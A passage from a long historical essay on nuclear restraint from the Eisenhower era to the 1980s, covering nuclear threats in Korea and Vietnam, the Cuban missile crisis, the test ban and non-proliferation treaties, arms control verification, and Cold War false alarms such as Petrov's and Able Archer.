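Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953. He and Dulles, his secretary of state, thought nuclear weapons were far more usable than Truman had. General Mark Clark, by then the commander in Korea, had a plan to advance north using nuclear weapons both in Korea and beyond it. In February he asked for bombs to be stationed in the region and for conditional authority to use them. The Joint Chiefs refused both requests and concealed from him that there were no complete weapons near his command.

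The services could not agree on what the bomb would achieve. Air force and navy staff thought that nuclear bombing might be enough to make China accept reasonable terms. The army chief, J. Lawton Collins, disagreed and attached so many preconditions to the options paper that they virtually ruled out battlefield use. Vice-President Richard Nixon suggested in May that drastic action might be better now than later, when the Soviet Union would have more bombs. Eisenhower dismissed the suggestion after remarking that the country "desperately" needed its European allies.

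On 20 May the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, approved a contingency plan that included nuclear strikes on China. Eisenhower said he was worried that the Soviet Union might retaliate against Japan. The plan required a year of preparation, which he did not order. The two sides signed an armistice two months after the council approved the plan.

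Dulles claimed in *Life* magazine in 1956 that an "unmistakable warning" of nuclear attack had brought China to terms. The records make this doubtful. In May 1953 he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might extend the area of conflict. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, give more weight to Stalin's death in March, the communist negotiators' eventual flexibility and the conventional bombing of North Korea. But Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon all believed that the threat had worked, and they kept making such threats.

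### The attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary

Dulles privately conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb in Korea "in the present state of world opinion," so he tried to change that opinion.

In October 1953 the administration adopted a policy paper, NSC 162/2, under which the armed forces would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions." *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes a two-part campaign that followed. In the first, practical part, the army, navy and air force added small "tactical" nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, to their plans. From December 1954, NATO commanders could base their plans on the prompt use of nuclear weapons against a Soviet attack, even if the Soviet Union had used none. Tactical weapons seemed cheaper than large conventional forces, and officials thought a threat to use them would be more believable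 if the weapons seemed normal. The new Joint Chiefs also feared that the Korean War had set a precedent of non-use.

The other part was persuasion, and Dulles spent about five years attacking what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. He pointed out that the Allies had destroyed German cities without atomic bombs. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1957 he wrote that, judging from recent tests, the blast and radiation of new weapons could be largely confined to chosen targets, so using them need not cause vast destruction. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could "lay their hands upon them."

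The campaign failed. In the mid-1950s, as protests against fallout from nuclear tests spread, polls began to show that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first. Dulles told the National Security Council in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that a country that used them there would look like a "ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier." He noted that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought such weapons were wrong on religious grounds. In August 1958 Eisenhower told enthusiastic advisers that the new bombs were tremendously powerful, but less so than world opinion.

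In Tannenwald's reading, Eisenhower and Dulles were adapting to a belief they did not share, and Dulles still expected the public to accept nuclear weapons eventually. Her evidence that the constraint existed is strong, because officials would otherwise have had no reason to complain about it in secret meetings. It also shows that the shock of 1945 had not settled whether nuclear weapons should be treated differently from other weapons. Eight years after Hiroshima, the government with the most nuclear weapons was trying to talk the public out of its aversion to them, and the military's assumption that they counted as conventional was still in dispute when Eisenhower left office in January 1961.

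### Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

In the spring of 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting French rule in Vietnam, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. France wanted American air strikes. Radford favoured them, and Pentagon planners considered using atomic bombs. Eisenhower would not intervene without the support of Congress and the allies, Britain refused to take part, and the garrison fell in May. Tannenwald lists this among the crises in which Eisenhower and Dulles linked hostile opinion at home and abroad to a nuclear taboo they disliked. It is a weaker case of nuclear restraint than Korea because the United States did not send conventional bombers either. The episode mostly shows reluctance to enter another Asian war.

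A few months later China began shelling Quemoy, Matsu and other small coastal islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The Eisenhower administration wrongly concluded that China was about to attack Taiwan itself. It sent aircraft carriers with nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower said publicly that if war broke out such weapons could be "used as a bullet or anything else." The administration was applying the normalisation campaign to a real crisis, and some senior officials seriously discussed carrying out the threat.

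The crisis eased in 1955 without a war. Eisenhower's circle concluded that the threat had worked. According to Burr and Kimball, the threat surprised Chinese leaders, who decided they needed nuclear weapons of their own. Such threats could therefore undermine one part of nuclear restraint, the limit on how many countries had the bomb, even while the tradition of non-use remained intact.

China shelled the islands again in 1958, and nuclear-armed carriers returned to the strait. This time Eisenhower told his commanders that if fighting started, they could use only conventional weapons at first. He told the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, that nuclear weapons were for the "big thing", meaning general war, because using them would "cross a completely different line."

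Burr and Kimball take Eisenhower's remark to Lloyd as a sign that he had come to see nuclear weapons as virtually taboo. Tannenwald's view that he never believed in the taboo fits the rest of his record better. He did not mention right or wrong in the remark, and he could have said the same thing out of fear that one small bomb would lead to general war. Whatever his motive, within about three years he had stopped comparing nuclear weapons to bullets and was defending the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons that Dulles had been calling false.

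### Vietnam

By the mid-1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons of many sizes, so scarcity was no longer a reason for restraint. In 1966 four physicists from JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, studied what tactical nuclear weapons could do in Southeast Asia. Using only military arguments, they concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage even if only the United States used them, because troops moving in small groups through forest were poor targets. They also concluded that American forces would suffer badly if the other side obtained nuclear weapons and used them in return, because the large American bases were excellent targets.

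Sam Cohen, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued strongly that nuclear weapons would be militarily useful in Vietnam, but nobody in authority would listen. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had privately advised both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and both apparently agreed.

Johnson's position was tested early in 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged the American base at Khe Sanh and some Pentagon and White House officials began studying nuclear options for saving it. Johnson stopped all of the planning. In Tannenwald's account, which the Arms Control Association review follows, Johnson found nuclear use morally unacceptable and did not think officials should even study it. He also had reasons to fear a leak, including the uproar it would have caused during an unpopular war. Still, his refusal to allow planning is some of the best evidence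 in the period for a taboo in the strict sense. Truman and Eisenhower had both approved plans for nuclear attacks they hoped never to make, and a president guided only by costs and benefits would normally want to see such a plan before rejecting it.

Nixon, who became president in 1969, was willing to make nuclear threats. Drawing on what he believed were the lessons of Korea, he developed what he called the "Madman Theory", the idea that an opponent would make concessions to a leader who seemed capable of excessive force. He wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to compromise. During 1969 he issued repeated warnings and prepared to escalate the war in October, but he called off the escalation because he feared upheaval at home.

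That month he secretly ordered the Pentagon to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces instead. Warships moved in unusual ways, and at the end of the alert bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew for 18 hours at a stretch over northern Alaska. The Soviet Union did nothing to help him in the negotiations. Burr and Kimball suggest that Soviet leaders may have found the alert pointless or not credible because the two countries were not in a crisis.

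Burr and Kimball also say that Nixon regarded nuclear weapons as militarily unusable in Vietnam. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, may have looked at nuclear options in 1969, but they expected condemnation at home and abroad if they used the weapons. Other people's revulsion restrained them, and that restraint would have given way if the public had stopped caring.

### The killing that continued

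Restraint about nuclear weapons did not extend to conventional bombing in any of these wars. In the summer of 1950, Truman sent ten nuclear-capable aircraft to Guam. They travelled with a larger bomber force that Vandenberg had proposed sending to destroy North Korean cities. The ten aircraft took no part in the bombing and later returned home, but the conventional campaign went on for three years.

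By common estimates, the Korean War killed two to three million people, most of them civilians. In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional explosives equal in power to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, according to Tannenwald. The Vietnamese government estimated in 1995 that the fighting between 1954 and 1975 had killed about two million civilians and 1.1 million communist soldiers and guerrillas. Those figures exclude South Vietnamese soldiers, the roughly 58,000 Americans who died, and the dead of the earlier war against France.

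## 1962 to 1991: the Cuban missile crisis and the treaties that followed

The United States had held back from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, against opponents that had none. In October 1962 it confronted the nuclear-armed Soviet Union, and a war would probably have killed millions of people on both sides. Within ten months of the crisis, the two governments concluded their first agreements to contain their nuclear rivalry, which they had failed to do in the years after Hiroshima.

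### The settlement of October 1962

On 14 October an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. All the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. On 26 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and air defences in Cuba shot down an American plane.

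Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter and privately granted the demand in the second. He sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive reproduces in translation, Robert Kennedy warned that if American planes returned fire, they would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. He said the president could get the missiles out of Turkey in four or five months but could say nothing about it publicly, because the news would tear NATO apart. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would dismantle the Cuban sites, and the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963.

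American officials denied for a quarter of a century that there had been a deal. Robert Kennedy had described it in his diary, but Theodore Sorensen, who edited the diary for publication, cut the passage and admitted this only in 1989. Until then, anyone who studied the crisis to learn how to handle a nuclear confrontation was relying on an edited version in which American firmness had won. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) traces how historians moved from that early story of brilliant management to their present view of a dangerous draw, reached through last-minute compromise and some luck.

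The crisis led most directly to the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up on 20 June 1963. It cut the time a message needed from hours to minutes. The link had two teleprinter circuits, one by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and the other by radio through Tangier. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the governments decided against a telephone because leaders would have depended on hurried translation, while a written message gave them time to read carefully before they answered. They used the link almost two dozen times during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, including to explain American fleet movements that might have looked hostile. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and neither side gave up anything to get it.

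### Fallout and the test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August 1963. The crisis cannot be its only cause, because the three countries had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. Pressure to limit testing had already come from concern about fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions release into the air. Wind carries some of it onto pasture and crops, and people then eat it in their food. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and strontium-90 collects in bone.

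On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a United Nations trust territory. The explosion was far larger than its designers expected, equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT, or about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. About five hours later a radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, where, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, many people took it for snow and played in it or ate it. The Americans evacuated more than 230 people from three atolls, including 28 of their own personnel, and the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* notes that Rongelap became uninhabitable. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen on the *Lucky Dragon*, about 80 miles from the test site. One of them died, and according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*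 (2003), radiation certainly played a role.

Estimates of the harm differ, even for the Marshall Islands. American government scientists have at different times predicted between 170 and 500 additional cancers among the islanders. The lower figure is small compared with the roughly 10,600 cancers the same population would have had without fallout, but the burden was very uneven. The National Cancer Institute attributed to the tests up to 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. Makhijani (2025), in *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands*, objects that even the atolls officially classed as low-exposure received average thyroid doses 60 per cent higher than those of people evacuated from Pripyat after the Chernobyl accident. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure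 from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, examined 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, about 60 per cent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers.

A government study completed in 2001 tentatively put the deaths from fallout in the United States at more than 11,000. The largest estimate, from Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, is that atmospheric tests will eventually cause at least two million cancer deaths worldwide and a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. The organisation campaigns against nuclear weapons, and estimates like this one multiply very small doses by a very large population, so they are right only if the smallest doses carry a proportionate risk, which scientists still dispute. On any of the estimates, nuclear weapons harmed many people during decades when no state used them in war.

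Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017. AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) puts the number of devices at more than 2,400, since some tests involved several explosions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In May 1954, two months after Bravo, President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that a pause in testing would put the Russians on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he said. The three countries stopped testing in late 1958 and held off for almost three years while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

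The negotiators could not agree on how to check a ban on underground tests. Distant instruments can detect a large explosion in the air, but a small one underground produces tremors much like those of a minor earthquake. In 1958 a conference of scientists from both sides had designed a network of 170 monitoring posts that would detect 90 per cent of underground tests with yields as small as 5,000 tonnes of TNT. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that the instruments could not identify.

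How many visits would have been enough? Let f be the share of unidentified tremors that inspectors visit each year. If they choose at random and always recognise a test when they reach one, a country that carries out n secret tests escapes detection with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

The American demand for 20 inspections a year was based on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If a fifth were inspected, a series of ten secret tests would escape detection about 11 per cent of the time. With the three inspections a year that the Soviet Union was prepared to allow, it would escape about 74 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, so three inspections would have been more effective than this simple calculation suggests. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five inspections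 a year.

By early 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections apart, but they disagreed about more than the number. Khrushchev regarded any inspector as a spy, and wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Stalin's negotiators had faced the same difficulty in 1946. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that unrestricted testing worldwide was more dangerous than an imperfectly verified ban. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing in every environment, and they had enough influence in the Senate to defeat a treaty.

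The governments got around the dispute by leaving out underground tests. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the other's territory. The negotiators in Moscow settled the text in only ten days. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a country could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed its borders.

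The Limited Test Ban Treaty gave the public what it most wanted, a reduction in fallout. France, which never signed, stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, and China stopped in 1980. But Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising vigorous underground testing, which went on for three decades. Kimball and Boese (2003) write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, the treaty unintentionally weakened public pressure for a complete test ban and other agreements. The protests had been strongest against the fallout, and many people lost interest in the weapons once it declined.

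### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Kennedy had also wanted a test ban to stop more countries, especially China, from getting the bomb. His envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The superpowers then worked together on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who has directed grants for nuclear security at two foundations, describes their cooperation in Asterisk as a tacit partnership between rivals who both expected a wave of new nuclear states.

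Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968. It lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons but forbids them to help others get any. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

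The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise of the non-nuclear members through what it calls safeguards. The system resembles a financial audit:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it.
2. Inspectors measure the material, count it and compare the result with the state's records.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.
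4. If a significant amount is missing and the state cannot explain why, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. But inspectors have trouble finding undeclared material by auditing declared stocks. In the early 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in the about 140 states that have agreed to it.

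The NPT also lets members run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants under inspection, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had proposed putting such plants under international ownership. A member can therefore build up the skills and material for a weapon and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater is likely to succeed.

### Limits on missiles and warheads

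On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The interim agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and on submarines for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and better missiles.

Neither government let inspectors in. They relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellite photographs, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. A missile silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig, so satellites could count silos reliably. The photographs could not show how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and engineers had recently learned to fit one missile with several, each aimed at a different target. Both countries then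 added thousands of warheads while keeping to the freeze on launchers.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited defences against missiles because they can undermine a rival's second-strike capability. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 950 of them. A defence able to stop 50 warheads would have made little difference against the original 1,000, but it might stop the whole retaliation. A government with such a defence could be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* also describes how better defence in one country encourages more offence in another. The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. Each side could check compliance by satellite because the large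 radars took years to build.

In December 1987, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. At Reykjavik the year before, they had discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons but failed to agree. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

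A total ban is easier to check than a limit because finding a single banned missile proves a violation, as Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had realised in 1946. Gorbachev also accepted intrusive inspections, which Stalin and Khrushchev had refused. American inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspection technology had improved since 1963, but the larger change was political. Gorbachev wanted to end the confrontation and had less to fear from revealing Soviet weakness. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and each side could keep the nuclear material from the warheads it removed.

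The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed on 31 July 1991, was the first to cut long-range weapons. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted by the treaty's rules. Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and have its nose opened, under a cover that hid the design, to count the warheads, which satellites could not see. The two sides also exchanged the radio data from missile tests. But the rules counted many bombers as carrying far fewer warheads than they could, and the treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range battlefield weapons. The ABM, INF and START I treaties have since ended.

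### The arsenals

The number of warheads did not follow the treaties closely. The American stockpile grew from about 300 in 1950 to 2,400 in 1955 and 18,600 in 1960, and peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile, known only from outside estimates, was about 1,600 in 1960. It overtook the American one in the late 1970s and peaked at around 40,000 in 1986. The world total also peaked that year, at between 64,000 and 70,000, depending on the estimate. Robichaud puts the two superpowers' weapons at 57,000 when the Cold War ended. By the mid-2020s the world total had fallen to about 12,000.

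Any restraint the superpowers learned from the Cuban crisis did not extend to the size of their arsenals, which roughly doubled in total over the next 24 years. The American stockpile fell by about a quarter between 1967 and 1986, but no treaty required this. The armed forces were retiring old weapons, many of them designed for air defence or the battlefield, as missiles became more accurate and took over their roles.

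Politics also explains much of the steep decline. The decline began in the late 1980s, when Gorbachev was already trying to end the Cold War. Some of the fastest cuts took place outside any treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Gorbachev made similar promises within days, and the two sides arranged no inspections. The collapse of the Soviet Union that December left Russia with little money or reason to maintain a huge arsenal.

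Arms control still made a difference. The INF Treaty led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles, and the two sides probably would not have destroyed all of them without an agreement. The ABM Treaty removed one reason to build more missiles. START I made the cuts in long-range weapons hard to reverse in secret, which mattered because the two governments did not yet trust each other. Robichaud's judgement that arms control slowed the growth of the arsenals is plausible, although nobody knows how many warheads the superpowers would have built without it. The deep reductions depended on a change in the superpowers' relationship, which the treaties helped to sustain.

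### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

Comparing today's nine nuclear states with Kennedy's 15 to 25 overstates the success of non-proliferation, which means limiting how many states or other actors hold a weapon. The comparison makes non-proliferation look like the greater success, but Kennedy's figure was never a neutral forecast. As a candidate in 1960, he cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). The actual number was five. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, repeated the warning while arguing for the test ban, and he spoke of what might happen "unless we are successful."

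The study behind Kennedy's warning was more moderate. In February 1963, McNamara had told him that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He added that many others might follow as the cost fell. Four of the eight built the bomb, though India and South Africa did so after 1973, and South Africa later dismantled its six weapons. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built it. The surprise is that the much wider spread McNamara thought might follow did not happen.

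The slow spread of nuclear weapons surprised most experts. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA named ten other states with the potential and the incentives to follow. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have joined the nuclear states, while around two dozen countries keep some of the technical capacity needed for a weapons programme.

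NPT members have an excellent record. Of the four states that have built nuclear weapons since 1968, India, Pakistan and South Africa had refused to join, and North Korea joined, cheated and left. But this record may overstate the treaty's effect, because members chose to join, and a government that has already decided against the bomb gives up little by signing. In the early years, the states with the strongest interest in a weapon mostly stayed out, and Robichaud compares the treaty of that period to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier."

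In three cases, a government's own choice or pressure from an ally mattered more to nuclear restraint than membership of the NPT. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes and stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s, yet neither built a bomb. Taiwan belonged to the treaty but worked towards a weapon until the United States forced it to stop.

Alliances were probably the main reason that the countries most able to build the bomb did not build it. West Germany and Japan had the industry and the money, but the United States promised to defend them and expected them to stay non-nuclear in return. The Soviet Union kept its own allies from trying. Non-proliferation is therefore an awkward example of people turning away from a terrible weapon, since many of the states that went without nuclear weapons relied on another state's readiness to use its own on their behalf.

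Cost also mattered, as it had for Sweden and Switzerland. The Nuclear Museum cites the historian Richard Rhodes's view that the test ban slowed proliferation by making tests much more expensive, since a new nuclear state that respected the ban had to test underground. Outside pressure was another deterrent. After the Indian test, exporting countries agreed to sell equipment on a "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. These measures did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, but they made a programme slower and riskier and gave hesitant governments another reason not to begin.

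Robichaud gives most weight to states' own choices. He argues that the great majority weighed the advantages and drawbacks of the bomb and decided that they did not want it, and that a shared norm against acquiring it grew out of the horror at using it. The claim about states' decisions is well supported. The influence of horror is harder to detect, because a government with a powerful ally, a limited budget and a threat of sanctions already had enough reasons to forgo the bomb. The NPT made the choice to forgo it easier to keep. A country that gives up the bomb has to worry that its neighbour is secretly building one, and inspections reduce that worry. In Latin America, 33 states went further and made their whole region a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a 1967 treaty. The NPT also gave exporters a common standard and gave sanctions a legal basis, so its influence increased as governments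 built on it after 1974.

### From Hiroshima to the treaties

The superpowers signed the test ban in August 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima, and did not agree to destroy any of their missiles until 1987. The shock of 1945 may have contributed to these agreements, but if so, its effect was slow and combined with that of later events, above all the Castle Bravo test, the Cuban crisis and the change of leadership in Moscow.

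| Agreement | Signed | Years after Hiroshima (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement | June 1963 | 18 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | May 1972 | 27 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | 42 |
| START I | July 1991 | 46 |

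## From the 1990s: disclosed close calls and what a record without nuclear war can prove

A close call is an accident, false alarm or crisis that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Governments kept most of the accidents and false alarms of the Cold War secret. Much of what historians now know about them came out after it ended, when Soviet veterans began to talk, East European archives opened and the United States declassified its own files. These disclosures made it harder to credit the absence of nuclear war to careful presidents and stable deterrence alone, because on several occasions the outcome seems to have depended on officers far below the head of government.

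### The submarine B-59, October 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. American ships and aircraft hunted them and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface. On the night of 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, one of the submarines, B-59, ran out of battery power and had to surface among its pursuers.

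The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Arkhipov described the scene in a talk at a 1997 Moscow conference, translated by the National Security Archive (2022). Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 cannon shells, while destroyers cut across the submarine's path. Savitsky, blinded by the lights, could not understand what was happening. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready.

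Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 charged its batteries and slipped away the next day.

The evidence for the order is weaker than the fame of the story suggests. Ketov was on a different submarine, and the B-59 officers who described the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he spoke only of what a captain might have done in such a moment and left out his own part. In an earlier version, which appeared in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* around the time of a 2002 conference in Havana, Arkhipov told Savitsky that the conditions for firing, a rupture of the hull, had not arisen.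 Neither version proves that Savitsky would have fired, or that a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to general war. But in both, the decision lay with a few exhausted men who could not reach Moscow, and the Americans did not know how close Savitsky had come to firing.

### The NORAD false alarm of November 1979

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken by a call from his military assistant, William Odom. Odom told him the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he waited for confirmation before calling him. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The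 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) takes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff.

The warning came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Software used to test the computers by simulating a Soviet attack had somehow fed its results into the live warning display. Pentagon officials told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives much the same explanation. The National Security Archive calls that explanation a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

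Radars and satellites without the same fault showed that the warning was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that officers doubted the warning from the start because tensions were low. Relations with Moscow were already poor, but there was no acute crisis that night.

Such alarms were fairly common. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that five weeks before the November alarm, Odom himself took a call reporting a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon, and told Brzezinski it was "chilling". Three more false alerts followed in May and June 1980. In June, a fault that the Pentagon traced to a 46-cent chip replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages. The messages then reported 2 and later 200 incoming missiles, and bomber crews started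 their engines.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but he was confident that "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data, would prevent any irreversible step. Those safeguards did not extend to Soviet officers. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and react to it, a defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure.

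### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system in service for only a year reported an American missile attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* follows the usual account, in which the screens showed five missiles and sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the alarm. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, since so small an attack would barely damage the Soviet arsenal and would provoke retaliation.

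In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz call a retaliatory strike "almost certain" in the political climate of that year, but they offer no evidence about what Soviet commanders would have done. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles points out that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion immediately. He argues that commanders who expected an attack would have challenged a watch officer who dismissed one.

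This is good evidence that the General Staff was not primed for war, and it makes "almost certain" hard to believe. It does not settle what would have happened if Petrov had passed the alarm on as genuine. The leadership would then have had at most 25 minutes to decide, with a trained officer telling them the missiles were real.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The danger, if there was any, came from how each side interpreted the other's preparations, not from an equipment failure. NATO was using new message formats, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

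In 1990 the American president's intelligence advisory panel reported on the Soviet reaction. According to extracts published by the National Security Archive (2016), the Warsaw Pact suspended all flights except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The panel thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO attack.

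Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, was the person best placed to make matters worse. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their alert level, Perroots advised him to watch and wait because the evidence did not justify raising it. Shortly before he retired in 1989, he wrote a memo warning that the exercise could have led to "a potentially disastrous situation." In it, he asked what might have happened if American forces had begun a precautionary alert of their own.

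Miles rejects the whole idea of a war scare. He draws on East German and Czechoslovak files and on interviews with Soviet officers:

- East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation.
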